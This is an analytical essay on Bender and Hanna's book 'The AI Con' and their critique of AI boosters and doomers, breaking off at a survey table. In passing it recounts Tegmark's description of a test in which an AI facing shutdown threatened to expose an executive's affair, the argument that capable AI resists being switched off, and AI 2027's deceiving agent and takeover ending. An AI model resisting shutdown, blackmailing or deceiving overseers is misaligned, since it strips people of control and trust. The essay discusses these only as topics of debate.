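# Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna on Tech Won't Save Us (2025): AI Boosters, AI Doomers and "The AI Con"

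## What is the episode, who speaks in it, and what is it about?

*Generative AI is Not Inevitable w/ Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna* is episode 277 of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, released on 22 May 2025. In the 53-minute episode, the host, technology critic Paris Marx, interviews Bender and Hanna about their book, *The AI Con*. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Hanna is a sociologist and the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, sound or video on request.

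Bender and Hanna gave the interview during a long book tour. According to Kirkus Reviews, Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on 13 May, nine days before the episode came out. Penguin's e-book edition appeared on the same day as the episode. Bender's list of appearances, *Media*, has seventeen podcast entries for that May. The show notes don't include a transcript, so the account of the argument below is based on the book and on other interviews that Bender and Hanna gave about it in 2025.

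### The host and the guests

Marx makes the show weekly in partnership with The Nation, a progressive American magazine, and listeners pay for much of it. Its motto, which appears on the episode's page, is "Silicon Valley wants to shape our future, but why should we let it?" Marx has written a book on what Silicon Valley gets wrong about transport. Bender and Hanna were therefore talking to someone who already shared much of their outlook.

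In January 2024, Marx had already recorded *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024) with Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR. They discussed a year of AI hype, AI companies' role in shaping regulation, and the technology industry's ties to Israel's military campaign in Gaza. Marx had also interviewed Hanna about the harms of generative AI for a series about data centres. Tech Won't Save Us' *Patreon Preview* is an extract from that bonus interview.

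Both guests have worked with Gebru. She and Bender, with others, co-wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which examined the risks of the trend towards ever larger language models. Bender (2026) summarises those risks as the models' environmental impact and financial cost, poorly documented training data full of dominant viewpoints "& worse", and machine-made text that could mislead people. Gebru's job at Google ended in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Hanna worked on the same Ethical AI team there and later followed Gebru to DAIR.

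Bender and Hanna host a podcast called Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, named after an American television series whose characters heckle bad films. They began it as a live stream in August 2022 and turned it into a podcast the following spring. In each episode they pick apart a piece of AI promotion, which they call a hype artifact. Bender calls the tone snarky, and the mockery is deliberate. In 2026 they went on another show, 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis*, to explain why they think it keeps the industry's claims in check. The podcast supplied much of the book's material, but Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that a book had to present its argument from the beginning, while the podcast could always respond to someone else's text. The manuscript went to press in late 2024, according to the design magazine Eye, so the book doesn't cover anything that happened in AI during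 2025.

### The terms of the argument

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in October 2025, Bender explained them by distinguishing a word's form, which is its spelling and sound, from its use, which is what a speaker is talking about. Fluent speakers encounter form and use together, so they forget that the two are separate. A language model, she said, records only which bits of words go with which other bits in its source text. In a 2020 thought experiment, Bender and a co-author imagined a very clever octopus that listens in on messages passing through an undersea cable. They argued that the octopus can learn only patterns of form because it has access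 to nothing else.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" sums up that view. "Stochastic" is a term from probability theory meaning "involving chance," and a parrot repeats speech without, as far as anyone knows, understanding it. Bender's description fits the first stage of training best. Later stages reward a model for answers that people rate as good or that pass automatic checks, and many of her critics think "predicting a likely next word" poorly describes the finished model.

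She also objects to the phrase "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy coined in 1955. In her view, it has never named a coherent set of technologies. It covers the software that decides who gets a welfare payment, the ranking of videos on TikTok, and chatbots. She told KQED that its main use over seventy years has been to raise money. Bender and Hanna use "AI hype" to mean exaggerating whatever is sold under that name so that people feel they must buy it, fund it or defer to it.

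They sort the most vocal people on AI into two camps. Boosters say that AI will soon bring great benefits and that companies should build it quickly. Doomers think that advanced AI may well destroy humanity. It is mostly critics who use the word "doomer". The people it describes would more likely say they worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. P(doom), pronounced "p doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale.

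The book opens with p(doom). In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine forums on AI, and at the eighth he asked the guests for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". Hanna told KQED that this was the wrong question, given the harms already under way, including fake pornography of real adults and children and automated targeting in war. She and Bender argue that boosters and doomers share the same position and disagree only about the outcome.

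None of this vocabulary appears in the episode's notes, which do not mention extinction. But the book has a chapter on the subject, subtitled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", according to the contents page in Penguin's sample.

### What the title denies

According to Tech Won't Save Us' notes, *Generative AI is Not Inevitable* covers the harms of generative AI, how the industry keeps the public invested while companies struggle with unmet promises, and what people can do to push back. Marx's text for The Nation, *Generative AI Is Not Inevitable* (2025), is nearly identical but a little sharper, with a reference to the industry's "ploys".

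The title responds to a common sales argument, that AI is coming whatever people choose and they can only adapt. Library Journal's review of *The AI Con* names the damage done by this framing as one of the book's main concerns. Hanna says the framing works because people fear missing out. Managers hear that competitors will leave them behind, teachers that they are failing to prepare their students for the job market, and workers that colleagues with the new tools will outpace them. When people ask Bender whether students who avoid AI will be left behind, she asks where everybody is going. The metaphor assumes a crowd running towards somewhere good, and she told KQED that she does not see that.

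The claim in the title makes most sense as a claim about decisions, such as whether a school district buys a tutoring system or whether a newsroom's contract allows machine-written articles. Someone makes each of these decisions and can refuse. This claim is much weaker than a forecast that generative AI will fail or fade, and easier to defend, but it leaves open how much any single refusal matters when most others accept.

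Bender described to KQED a habit she calls "citations to the future", in which a product's makers admit that it has faults now but say the next version will fix them. Nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon, she said, by promising that a later model will get 50. She thinks AI is the only technology that people are expected to judge by its promises. That goes too far, since investors in fusion power and new drugs judge them almost entirely that way. But the comparison with the car is fair for someone deciding whether to use a tool today.

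She also objects to sentences that make the software the actor, such as "AI needs lots of data," which leaves out the people amassing the data and makes the system sound more impressive than it is. Pressure to use AI comes from the companies that sell it, and also from middle managers who have accepted the pitch and tell their staff to find some way to be more productive with it.

### Harms and how to push back

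Bender and Hanna recorded their conversation with Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press, on the day Marx's episode came out. They discussed many of the topics listed in the notes for Marx's episode.

The AI Con argues that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. Hanna's example came from Microsoft, where the coding assistant Copilot had proposed a change to the company's .NET software to deal with an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few. As she recalled, the change added a check for the error without fixing its cause, and an engineer then had to coax tests out of the tool. Hanna called this an anecdote and also cited a Danish survey of some 25,000 workers, which she said found no real gain in productivity once the new tasks created by the tools were counted. Both examples concern tools from early 2025 or before, and this kind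 of evidence goes out of date quickly.

Hanna's other example was software that two local nonprofits bought to speed up building permits after the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. She objected that it sidesteps the city's planners and their careful work. She did not point to a permit that it had got wrong.

The only article that Tech Won't Save Us links to is a New York Magazine report on ChatGPT in education, and Hanna brought up what seems to be the same report with Hendrix. She did not want to call the students' behaviour cheating, because the word puts all the blame on people with jobs, families and too many classes. She wants teachers to redesign their courses around kinds of learning that do not reduce to a finished text, even if that is less efficient. Bender joked that nobody assigns essays to keep the world's supply of student essays topped up. Her point was that teachers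 assign them for the thinking that goes into them. The argument is strong for schoolwork and for any other writing that people do to work something out. It is much weaker against using a chatbot for a form letter, where people only want the text.

Bender suggests questions that she says anyone can ask about a technology without knowing how it works, whether they are choosing an app, buying for a whole department, or fighting a purchase as an activist. She starts by talking about "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence." She then asks what the system is automating, what goes in, what comes out, and whether anyone could sensibly get from the input to the output. Speech transcription passes because a recording contains enough information to produce the text, even if the software makes mistakes. A program that is supposed to spot criminals from photographs of faces fails because "criminal"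 is a social category that can't be found in a face.

A system that gets this far raises harder questions. Whose labour went into it? Does the training data resemble the situations in which the buyer will use it? How did the makers evaluate it, and does that evaluation match the buyer's purpose? The next questions are about power. Why automate this at all? Who benefits, who might suffer, and what can they do about it? If the seller can't or won't answer, Bender takes that as a strong reason to say no.

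Chatbots fit awkwardly into this scheme because they can take in and produce any text, which leaves no particular task to check. In a remark about Google's Gemini on her *Media* page, Bender writes that "everything machines" are effectively impossible to evaluate and therefore not appropriate technology. But a hospital or law firm can still test a general system on the one job it has in mind, and Bender seems to ask for this kind of test in her own question about evaluation.

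Much of the advice concerns unions, because individual refusal only helps people who are free to refuse. Hanna's best-known example is the Writers Guild of America, which struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms on generative AI. She also named the unions at Law360, a legal news service, and Ziff Davis, the owner of Mashable, along with a Pennsylvania public service union that has set up its own technology committee. Some gig workers in California have had success using the state's privacy law to claim rights over the data their jobs generate. Data labellers and content moderators for AI companies have also begun to organise, in Africa and elsewhere. Bender values these efforts even while they are small, because they reveal human work that companies market as fully automatic.

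Hanna acknowledged that few American workers belong to a union and that organising across borders is hard, and she told Hendrix she did not know whether organising would burst the bubble. But she claimed that where regulation is missing, organised labour has had some of the most effective control over how employers use these tools. That morning, the House of Representatives had just passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate stripped out in July. Bender responded to the gloomy outlook by saying that laws protecting the right to organise are an important kind of AI regulation.

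## Why do Bender and Hanna say that boosters and doomers hold the same position?

Bender told KQED in autumn 2025 that boosters and doomers both say that AI is a thing and that it is imminent and inevitable. Boosters then say it will solve all our problems, while doomers say it will kill us all. She called these "the same position with just a different twist at the end". She had made a similar comparison that spring on Voices of VR, a podcast about virtual reality that interviewed her and Hanna the day before Marx's episode came out. There she also said that both camps expect AI to be extremely powerful. She complained that boosters and doomers present themselves as the two ends of a scale, and that journalists then ask everybody else where in the middle they stand.

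Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. "AI" is a marketing term that covers several unlike kinds of automation, as Bender and Hanna argue in their first chapter, most of which is in Penguin's sample of the book.
2. Boosters and doomers both treat AI as a single thing that is about to arrive and that nobody can stop, as Bender told KQED.
3. To say that a product could kill everyone is to say that it is powerful, which is also from the KQED interview.
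4. The probabilities that people give for doom come from fantasy and not from data, according to the book's opening pages.

In Chapter 6, Bender and Hanna also attack AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Several reviewers quote the chapter. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Newsletter, is the most hostile of them and quotes it at the greatest length, in *"The AI Con" Con*.

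### One name for many machines

Bender and Hanna sort what companies sell as AI into five kinds of automation. Some systems automate decisions, such as who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment. Others classify things, such as by finding all the photos of Grandma on a phone or matching a frame of security footage to a database of driving licences. Recommender systems choose what people see next on Netflix or Amazon. Other systems convert information from one format to another, as in transcription and machine translation. The last kind is generative AI, which they prefer to call "synthetic media machines".

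They think using one name for all five leads people to trust the wrong systems. Bender said on Voices of VR that people who believe a camera's autofocus and ChatGPT's fluent answers come from the same technology will more readily accept "AI" in social services or scientific peer review. Sellers also choose when to use the name. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. Before the 2010s, when the field was out of favour with funders, companies sold speech synthesis and machine translation without the label.

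Adelstein answers that almost no word has a precise definition, and that "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans" would do well enough for AI. His definition includes calculators, but his general point holds, since people know things even though philosophers have never agreed on what knowledge is.

The dispute matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, a book extract published by Live Science, Bender and Hanna object that general intelligence has no accepted definition. They note that OpenAI has left its board to decide when the company has achieved AGI. The lack of a definition makes AGI a vague thing to promise investors, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a machine that can do most people's jobs.

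Testing is a better reason to care about the definition. Globaia sets out four definitions of AGI, ranging from systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work to a program with its own worries and feelings. It also reports an argument by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that engineers cannot test a system for safety if it is supposed to do any task under any circumstance. That seems right, at least if the tests must guarantee safety in every use. But it is a reason to fear general systems more, and a doomer could readily accept it.

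The claim that "AI" lumps unlike things together still holds, and it is a useful warning to anyone buying software. It applies less to the newest chatbots, because a single model can now transcribe, translate, sort photographs and recommend a film.

### Imminent and inevitable

Many people in the industry do talk as if nobody could stop AI. In *The A.I. Con*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast Because Language, Bender paraphrased a familiar pitch that companies must have everyone's data and all this capital because otherwise someone else, usually China, will build the bad AI first. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes the AI safety community as similarly believing that AI systems will "inevitably surpass" human reasoning.

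Many of the best-known doomers, however, think there is still a choice to make, and they want governments to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a conditional that implies nobody should build it. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat and asked why there had been no pause and no international treaty like the ones on nuclear weapons.

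Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, went through clips of that panel on their podcast. Bender objected to the treaty because nuclear agreements bound governments on their own weapons, while this one would have governments promise to regulate private companies. But governments made that kind of promise in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that private firms were making. Her more basic objection came when David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, said he would be surprised if superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, took twenty years. Bender said she would be surprised too, because "I think it's never gonna happen". Her disagreement with the doomers is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build such a machine, and has little to do with inevitability.

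Chapter 6 nevertheless bases its case against alignment on rejecting a premise. In a passage that Adelstein quotes, Bender and Hanna say that the idea of alignment assumes "that AI development is inevitable", which they dispute. They argue that what companies now sell as AI does not work for, or help, most people on earth, and that nobody has a clear definition of AI. They also argue that no solid evidence shows that seventy years of research are leading to it, and that mass automation is not socially desirable.

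Adelstein replies that a government can plan for bioweapons without thinking that anyone is bound to make them. He is right, and the claim he is answering looks like the clearest mistake in the chapter. He is less fair to the point about desirability, which he dismisses because undesirable things can also be inevitable. Bender and Hanna think that calling something "inevitable" is a way of telling people they have no say in it. If people do have a say, the question to discuss is whether they want mass automation.

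Hanna gave KQED a stronger argument against alignment. She said that many of the people who work on it have jobs in the industry and are not against building AI. Planning for bioweapons does look different when the planners work for the companies that build the AI. But she chose a poor example, *AI 2027*, a forecast in which one of two endings is human extinction. She said its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024.

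Many people in both camps expect very powerful AI to arrive within years or a few decades, but it is a stretch to call that shared forecast a shared position. Two engineers may agree that a company can finish a dam by next summer, but if one wants the electricity and the other wants to halt the work because a town lies in the valley, most people would say they disagree about the dam.

### Powerful enough to kill everyone

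Bender told KQED that doomerism is "another kind of AI hype". In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, the science writer John Horgan summarises her argument: talk of doom implies that AI has extraordinary powers, just as talk of miracle cures does. The book's first chapter links doomerism to older stories about creations that turn on their makers, from the golem and Frankenstein's monster to the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bender and Hanna say that such stories benefit the people building AI by making them seem powerful, even godlike. Scroll.in's reviewer understands the book to be charging boosters and doomers with sharing a religious-like faith in technology.

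A warning that AI could cause human extinction does imply that AI is powerful. But Bender and Hanna use "hype" to mean exaggeration, so a warning is hype only if the technology is weaker than the warning implies. They can't show that AI is weak by calling the warnings hype, because calling them hype already assumes it. Their support for that assumption has to come mainly from Bender's argument that language models learn the form of words but not their meaning.

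A claim can also be true even if it helps a company sell its product. Smoke alarm companies benefit from people's fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A seller's interest in warnings of extinction is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are correct.

Bender and Hanna's best reply is that the evidence is hard to examine closely. On Voices of VR, Bender described a closed community whose members cite one another's unreviewed papers and company blog posts, and who sometimes claim that frequent citation is a form of peer review. She said some of the papers don't specify what data the researchers used. Hanna added that OpenAI and Anthropic now often just post papers on their own websites. It makes sense to discount evidence that comes from the seller and that outsiders can't inspect, but Adelstein points to new mathematical proofs by AI, which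 mathematicians can check without trusting the company.

Hanna also told KQED that boosters and doomers are often the same people, or move in the same circles. In the Live Science extract, she and Bender name Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen as examples. They say both men believe that AGI is close and could end humanity if someone develops it badly, but fund it anyway. According to the technology journalist Christopher Wink's reading notes on the book, *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (2026), Bender and Hanna attack Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as "anti-safety" in chapter 6. That is hard to reconcile with their description of him in the extract, because a man who campaigns against AI safety seems to be only a booster.

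### The number and the cases against it

The people Schumer asked about p(doom) at the forum included Yoshua Bengio, who has one of the highest honours in computer science; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness; and Stuart Russell, an influential professor of computer science. The answers in the room ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say that the notation makes p(doom) look like a sophisticated measure, when the estimates are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They suspect that powerful people like it because it lets them imagine themselves as heroes.

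Bender and Hanna contrast that number with people whom automated systems have already hurt. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to a frame of video showing someone else committing a theft. The detectives did not acknowledge their error until Williams held the printed frame next to his face. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after software matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. They held her for eleven hours, and she began to have contractions. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people in known cases of false matches.

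Bender and Hanna's next case is apps that "undress" people in photographs. Teenagers use these apps to make fake pornography of their classmates. Bender and Hanna report that 99% of deepfakes show women. Their last case is the war in Gaza, where in 2023 the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to expand its range of targets, which came to include residential tower blocks where a single member of Hamas might live. A former officer said that the system enabled a "mass assassination factory".

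These harms are serious, and they make a good case for spending a senator's time differently, but they aren't evidence for or against a risk of extinction. Bender and Hanna also describe AI as five different kinds of automation, which makes it hard to infer what a language model might do from a face-matching error in Detroit.

Bender and Hanna have a stronger case about the missing data. When experts in one room give answers from 0 to 90%, they are not measuring anything. The forecasters' record is poor too. According to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that computers would overtake humanity in 2021, soon moved the date to 2025, and also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010.

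People with very different views make similar complaints. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, write that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers "lengthy parables and analogies" where they looked for evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the same criticism of predictions that AGI is only a few years away. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and have put a lot of it into AI safety. Barnett and colleagues are clearly boosters, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky complicates the idea that the two camps agree.

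In chapter 6, Bender and Hanna say that doomers are making an extraordinary claim and need extraordinary evidence. Adelstein asks what is so extraordinary about it, given that companies are trying to build very intelligent machines and have every incentive to make them useful. His argument supports the claim that such machines could be dangerous, but the claim that they could kill everybody is still extraordinary by any standard. However, nobody can collect statistics on an event that would happen only once, and requiring them would rule out every warning until it was too late. Bender and Hanna write as if the lack of data made the probability negligible, when it actually leaves the probability unknown.

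Adelstein also objects to the chapter's description of the danger as machines becoming "sentient" enough to have interests of their own, because a system that pursues a long-term goal could kill people without feeling anything. At Sanders's panel, the physicist Max Tegmark gave the usual version of this argument, that a sufficiently smart AI with any goal will resist being switched off because it couldn't reach the goal if it were off. He described a test in which an AI learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found evidence in the company's email that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him.

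Bender dismissed the test as interactive fiction. She said Anthropic's staff had made up a story with their model Claude, which produced a sequence of tokens that roughly matched Tegmark's account. That may be a fair description, but a blackmail email is also just a sequence of words, and a program with access to an outbox can send one. Bender came close to granting this in the same episode, when she described AI agents as text machines that people have "hooked up to other software", resulting in random actions in the world. She also said that viruses and bacteria can wipe people out, to argue that intelligence does not decide which species dominates. The example also supports Adelstein, since a virus has no mind.

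The rest of their answer concerns responsibility. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, noted that nobody talks about nuclear bombs as if they made decisions. Hanna wanted to know who connects these tools to critical systems and how much control they hand over. Those are the right questions for assigning blame, but they don't cover what an agent might do once somebody has connected it.

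### Longtermism, eugenics and the refusal to join forces

In chapter 6, Bender and Hanna trace longtermism to the "Anglo-American eugenics movement". By Adelstein's account, the only evidence they give is that Julian Huxley, who coined the term "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to improve the human body and mind. Wink's notes show that Bender and Hanna also use Gebru's label TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

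Adelstein answers that even if a eugenicist had invented the word "con", Bender and Hanna's book would not be mired in eugenics. He responds similarly to the book's account of the racist origins of IQ, noting that a eugenicist founded Planned Parenthood, which tells people little about whether it is a good institution. An idea's origin does not refute it, but the history would matter if it still shaped what people do now, and Bender and Hanna have one good example of that. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The team cited a 1994 editorial for a definition of intelligence. That editorial defended *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. When Bender and Hanna told Bubeck what the editorial said, he and his co-authors removed both the citation and the definition. Truthdig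 makes a similar charge about the present, that Yudkowsky and Soares are hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. If that is true, people should be wary of the future those two want, but it does not affect whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

Bender and Hanna also say that longtermists argue for discounting today's suffering for the sake of trillions of future people in space. Adelstein says he knows of no longtermist who argues this. The usual argument is that the future will contain a great many people, that they matter, and that what people do now can make their lives better or worse. He adds that effective altruists fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) makes a fairer criticism of longtermism, that a dogmatic believer would willingly sacrifice the well-being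 of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This criticism addresses what longtermism recommends rather than where it came from. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone now alive.

Around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in late 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, linked worries about catastrophe with the harms that Bender and Hanna study. Bender and Hanna did not want the two connected because the fields, in a phrase Wink quotes, "start from different premises". Their own work starts from civil and human rights, and they think the other side starts from fake scenarios. Aaron Hughey's (2025) review, *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes a more practical reason. Joining forces would mean "constantly having to fight for the very validity of the issues", which would use up the time they need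 to work on them. That reason holds even if the doomers are sincere and turn out to be right.

In a passage of the chapter that Walters (2025) quotes in *The ouroboros of hype*, Bender and Hanna also question the sincerity of people who claim to care about humanity's future. They write that such people should be doing all they can to build political support for cutting carbon emissions, but instead there is a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. This is a fair criticism of executives who say they fear extinction and keep building. It doesn't apply to doomers who want the building to stop, because a halt would also save energy.

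## Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies and distract from present harms?

Bender and Hanna also object that extinction warnings, even sincere ones, help the companies that build AI and draw attention away from people whom automated systems are hurting now. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them whatever the odds of extinction are.

### How close the warners are to the companies

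Some of the people who warn of extinction run AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender and Hanna think the connection between these warnings and the companies extends well beyond chief executives. In *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), an April episode of their podcast, they spent most of an hour on AI 2027, a forecast that five writers had published online earlier that month.

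AI 2027 is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over AI research and so improve faster and faster. Staff come to suspect that one agent, Agent-4, is deceiving them, but a committee of managers and government officials votes six to four to keep using it. In the worse of the two endings, a later system waits while robots fill the world's factories, then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

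Bender admitted that the writers look fringe, but she noted that they quote OpenAI, and that reviewers at mainstream AI conferences expect researchers to test their work against OpenAI's models. She therefore thought the forecast was not far removed from ordinary AI research. Hanna added that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI with safety in mind. She thought the intended readers were people such as Elon Musk and David Sacks, and that the story's race with China repeated a theme OpenAI was already using. This last point is a good one, because a warning that a rival is about to get there first also gives a company a reason to hurry.

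But Kokotajlo, the lead author, no longer worked at OpenAI, despite what Hanna later told KQED. In the April episode, Bender had read out the words "Former OpenAI researcher" from his biography. This matters for a claim about who gains, because an employee's salary depends on the company doing well, while a former employee may just know the company and dislike what he saw there.

The plot is also a strange advertisement for AI companies, since OpenBrain's leaders talk themselves into believing that quick fixes have worked, and everyone dies. Bender found it odd that writers who care about AI safety had made the safety staff look like bumbling losers. That portrayal makes more sense if they wanted readers to distrust companies like OpenBrain.

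Bender and Hanna could reply that a warning's effect doesn't depend on its author's motive. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, explains how the effect might work. It argues that companies' profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes, so the risk costs a company nothing today. The company can fund safety research, look responsible, and avoid answering for harms that might lead to a fine or a lawsuit this year.

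That argument is better than the one about advertising. It applies when a company warns of extinction and asks only for research, but not when a warning comes with a demand for a law, because a law can cost a company money long before any superintelligence exists.

### The people who want companies to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. A company that hopes to build superintelligence seems unlikely to gain from either.

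Bender and Hanna had answered an earlier version of this objection in a May 2026 episode with Nathalie Maréchal about Sanders's panel. Bender granted that David Krueger sounded as if he were holding technology companies to account, and she guessed that this was how such people had won Sanders over. Maréchal called it the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She said that effective altruists are feuding with the technology industry's right wing, so progressives in Washington take them for allies. It helps that effective altruists fund fellowships and think tanks and were "pouring money" into congressional primaries. Bender advised following that money, which she said would show that neither side represents most people on the planet.

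Hanna's more specific complaint was about Tegmark, who told Sanders that he wanted the "great upsides of AI" without superintelligence. She took this to mean he would be content to leave alone the industry's concentrated power and its alliance with the Trump administration. She is right that a ban on one future product would let companies keep selling everything they sell now. But a campaign can fail to address the harms Hanna cares about most without helping the companies, and this one seeks to ban one of the things they most want to build.

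### Where the political money went

The AI industry's money is easier to trace than it was when the book came out, because the industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Most of that spending went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs worked against each other.

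Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It took in $50.1 million in 2025, according to federal filings cited in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of election spending, lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

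Public First, which launched a few months later, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence elections, though the gifts could free up other money for that purpose. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First Action had other donors too. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said in June, before Anthropic's second gift, that it had raised more than $80 million.

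The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that this race accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

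Investors with some of the largest stakes in AI paid millions to keep out of Congress a man who had turned safety concerns into law. This counts against the claim that warnings of extinction serve the industry as a whole, since these investors could have welcomed the warnings as free publicity.

But Bender's suspicion of the money holds up in part, since AI fortunes finance both sides. Critics quoted by Citation Needed think Anthropic is pushing for rules that would benefit its own business, and some of its proposals do look convenient. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would slow its Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on competitors who train their models on another company's outputs. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and again more than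 OpenAI. It is harder to explain by self-interest why Anthropic also asked for independent testing, civil penalties, and a government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own.

The same announcement is good evidence for Bender's view that warnings work as advertising. To explain its second gift, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that in the wrong hands a model like it could threaten hospitals and the energy grid. A paragraph later Anthropic promised "a century of progress in a decade". A reader could come away frightened, impressed or both. But the flaws are not just rhetoric, because the makers of the software can check them.

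Fear of AI may impress investors and generals, but it did little to help the industry with voters. Rick Claypool, a researcher at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and unrequested AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, and that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest contests lost. One was Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

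Some of the fear inside the companies seems genuine. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest models are too unsafe to release. People who want to keep a product off the market are unlikely to be trying to promote it. Companies do get some benefit from looking powerful, including from having built something they dare not sell, but there is little sign that this is why most people give the warnings. A large part of the industry also spends money to defeat bills based on these warnings.

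### What the survey experiments found

The second claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, was widespread by the summer of 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 article by Hanna and Bender as one source of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

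They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short opening texts, all on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

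If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should be less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than the control group. The table shows the change the extinction headlines produced. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will appear to show an effect by chance. The P values in brackets are corrected for this, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

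| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
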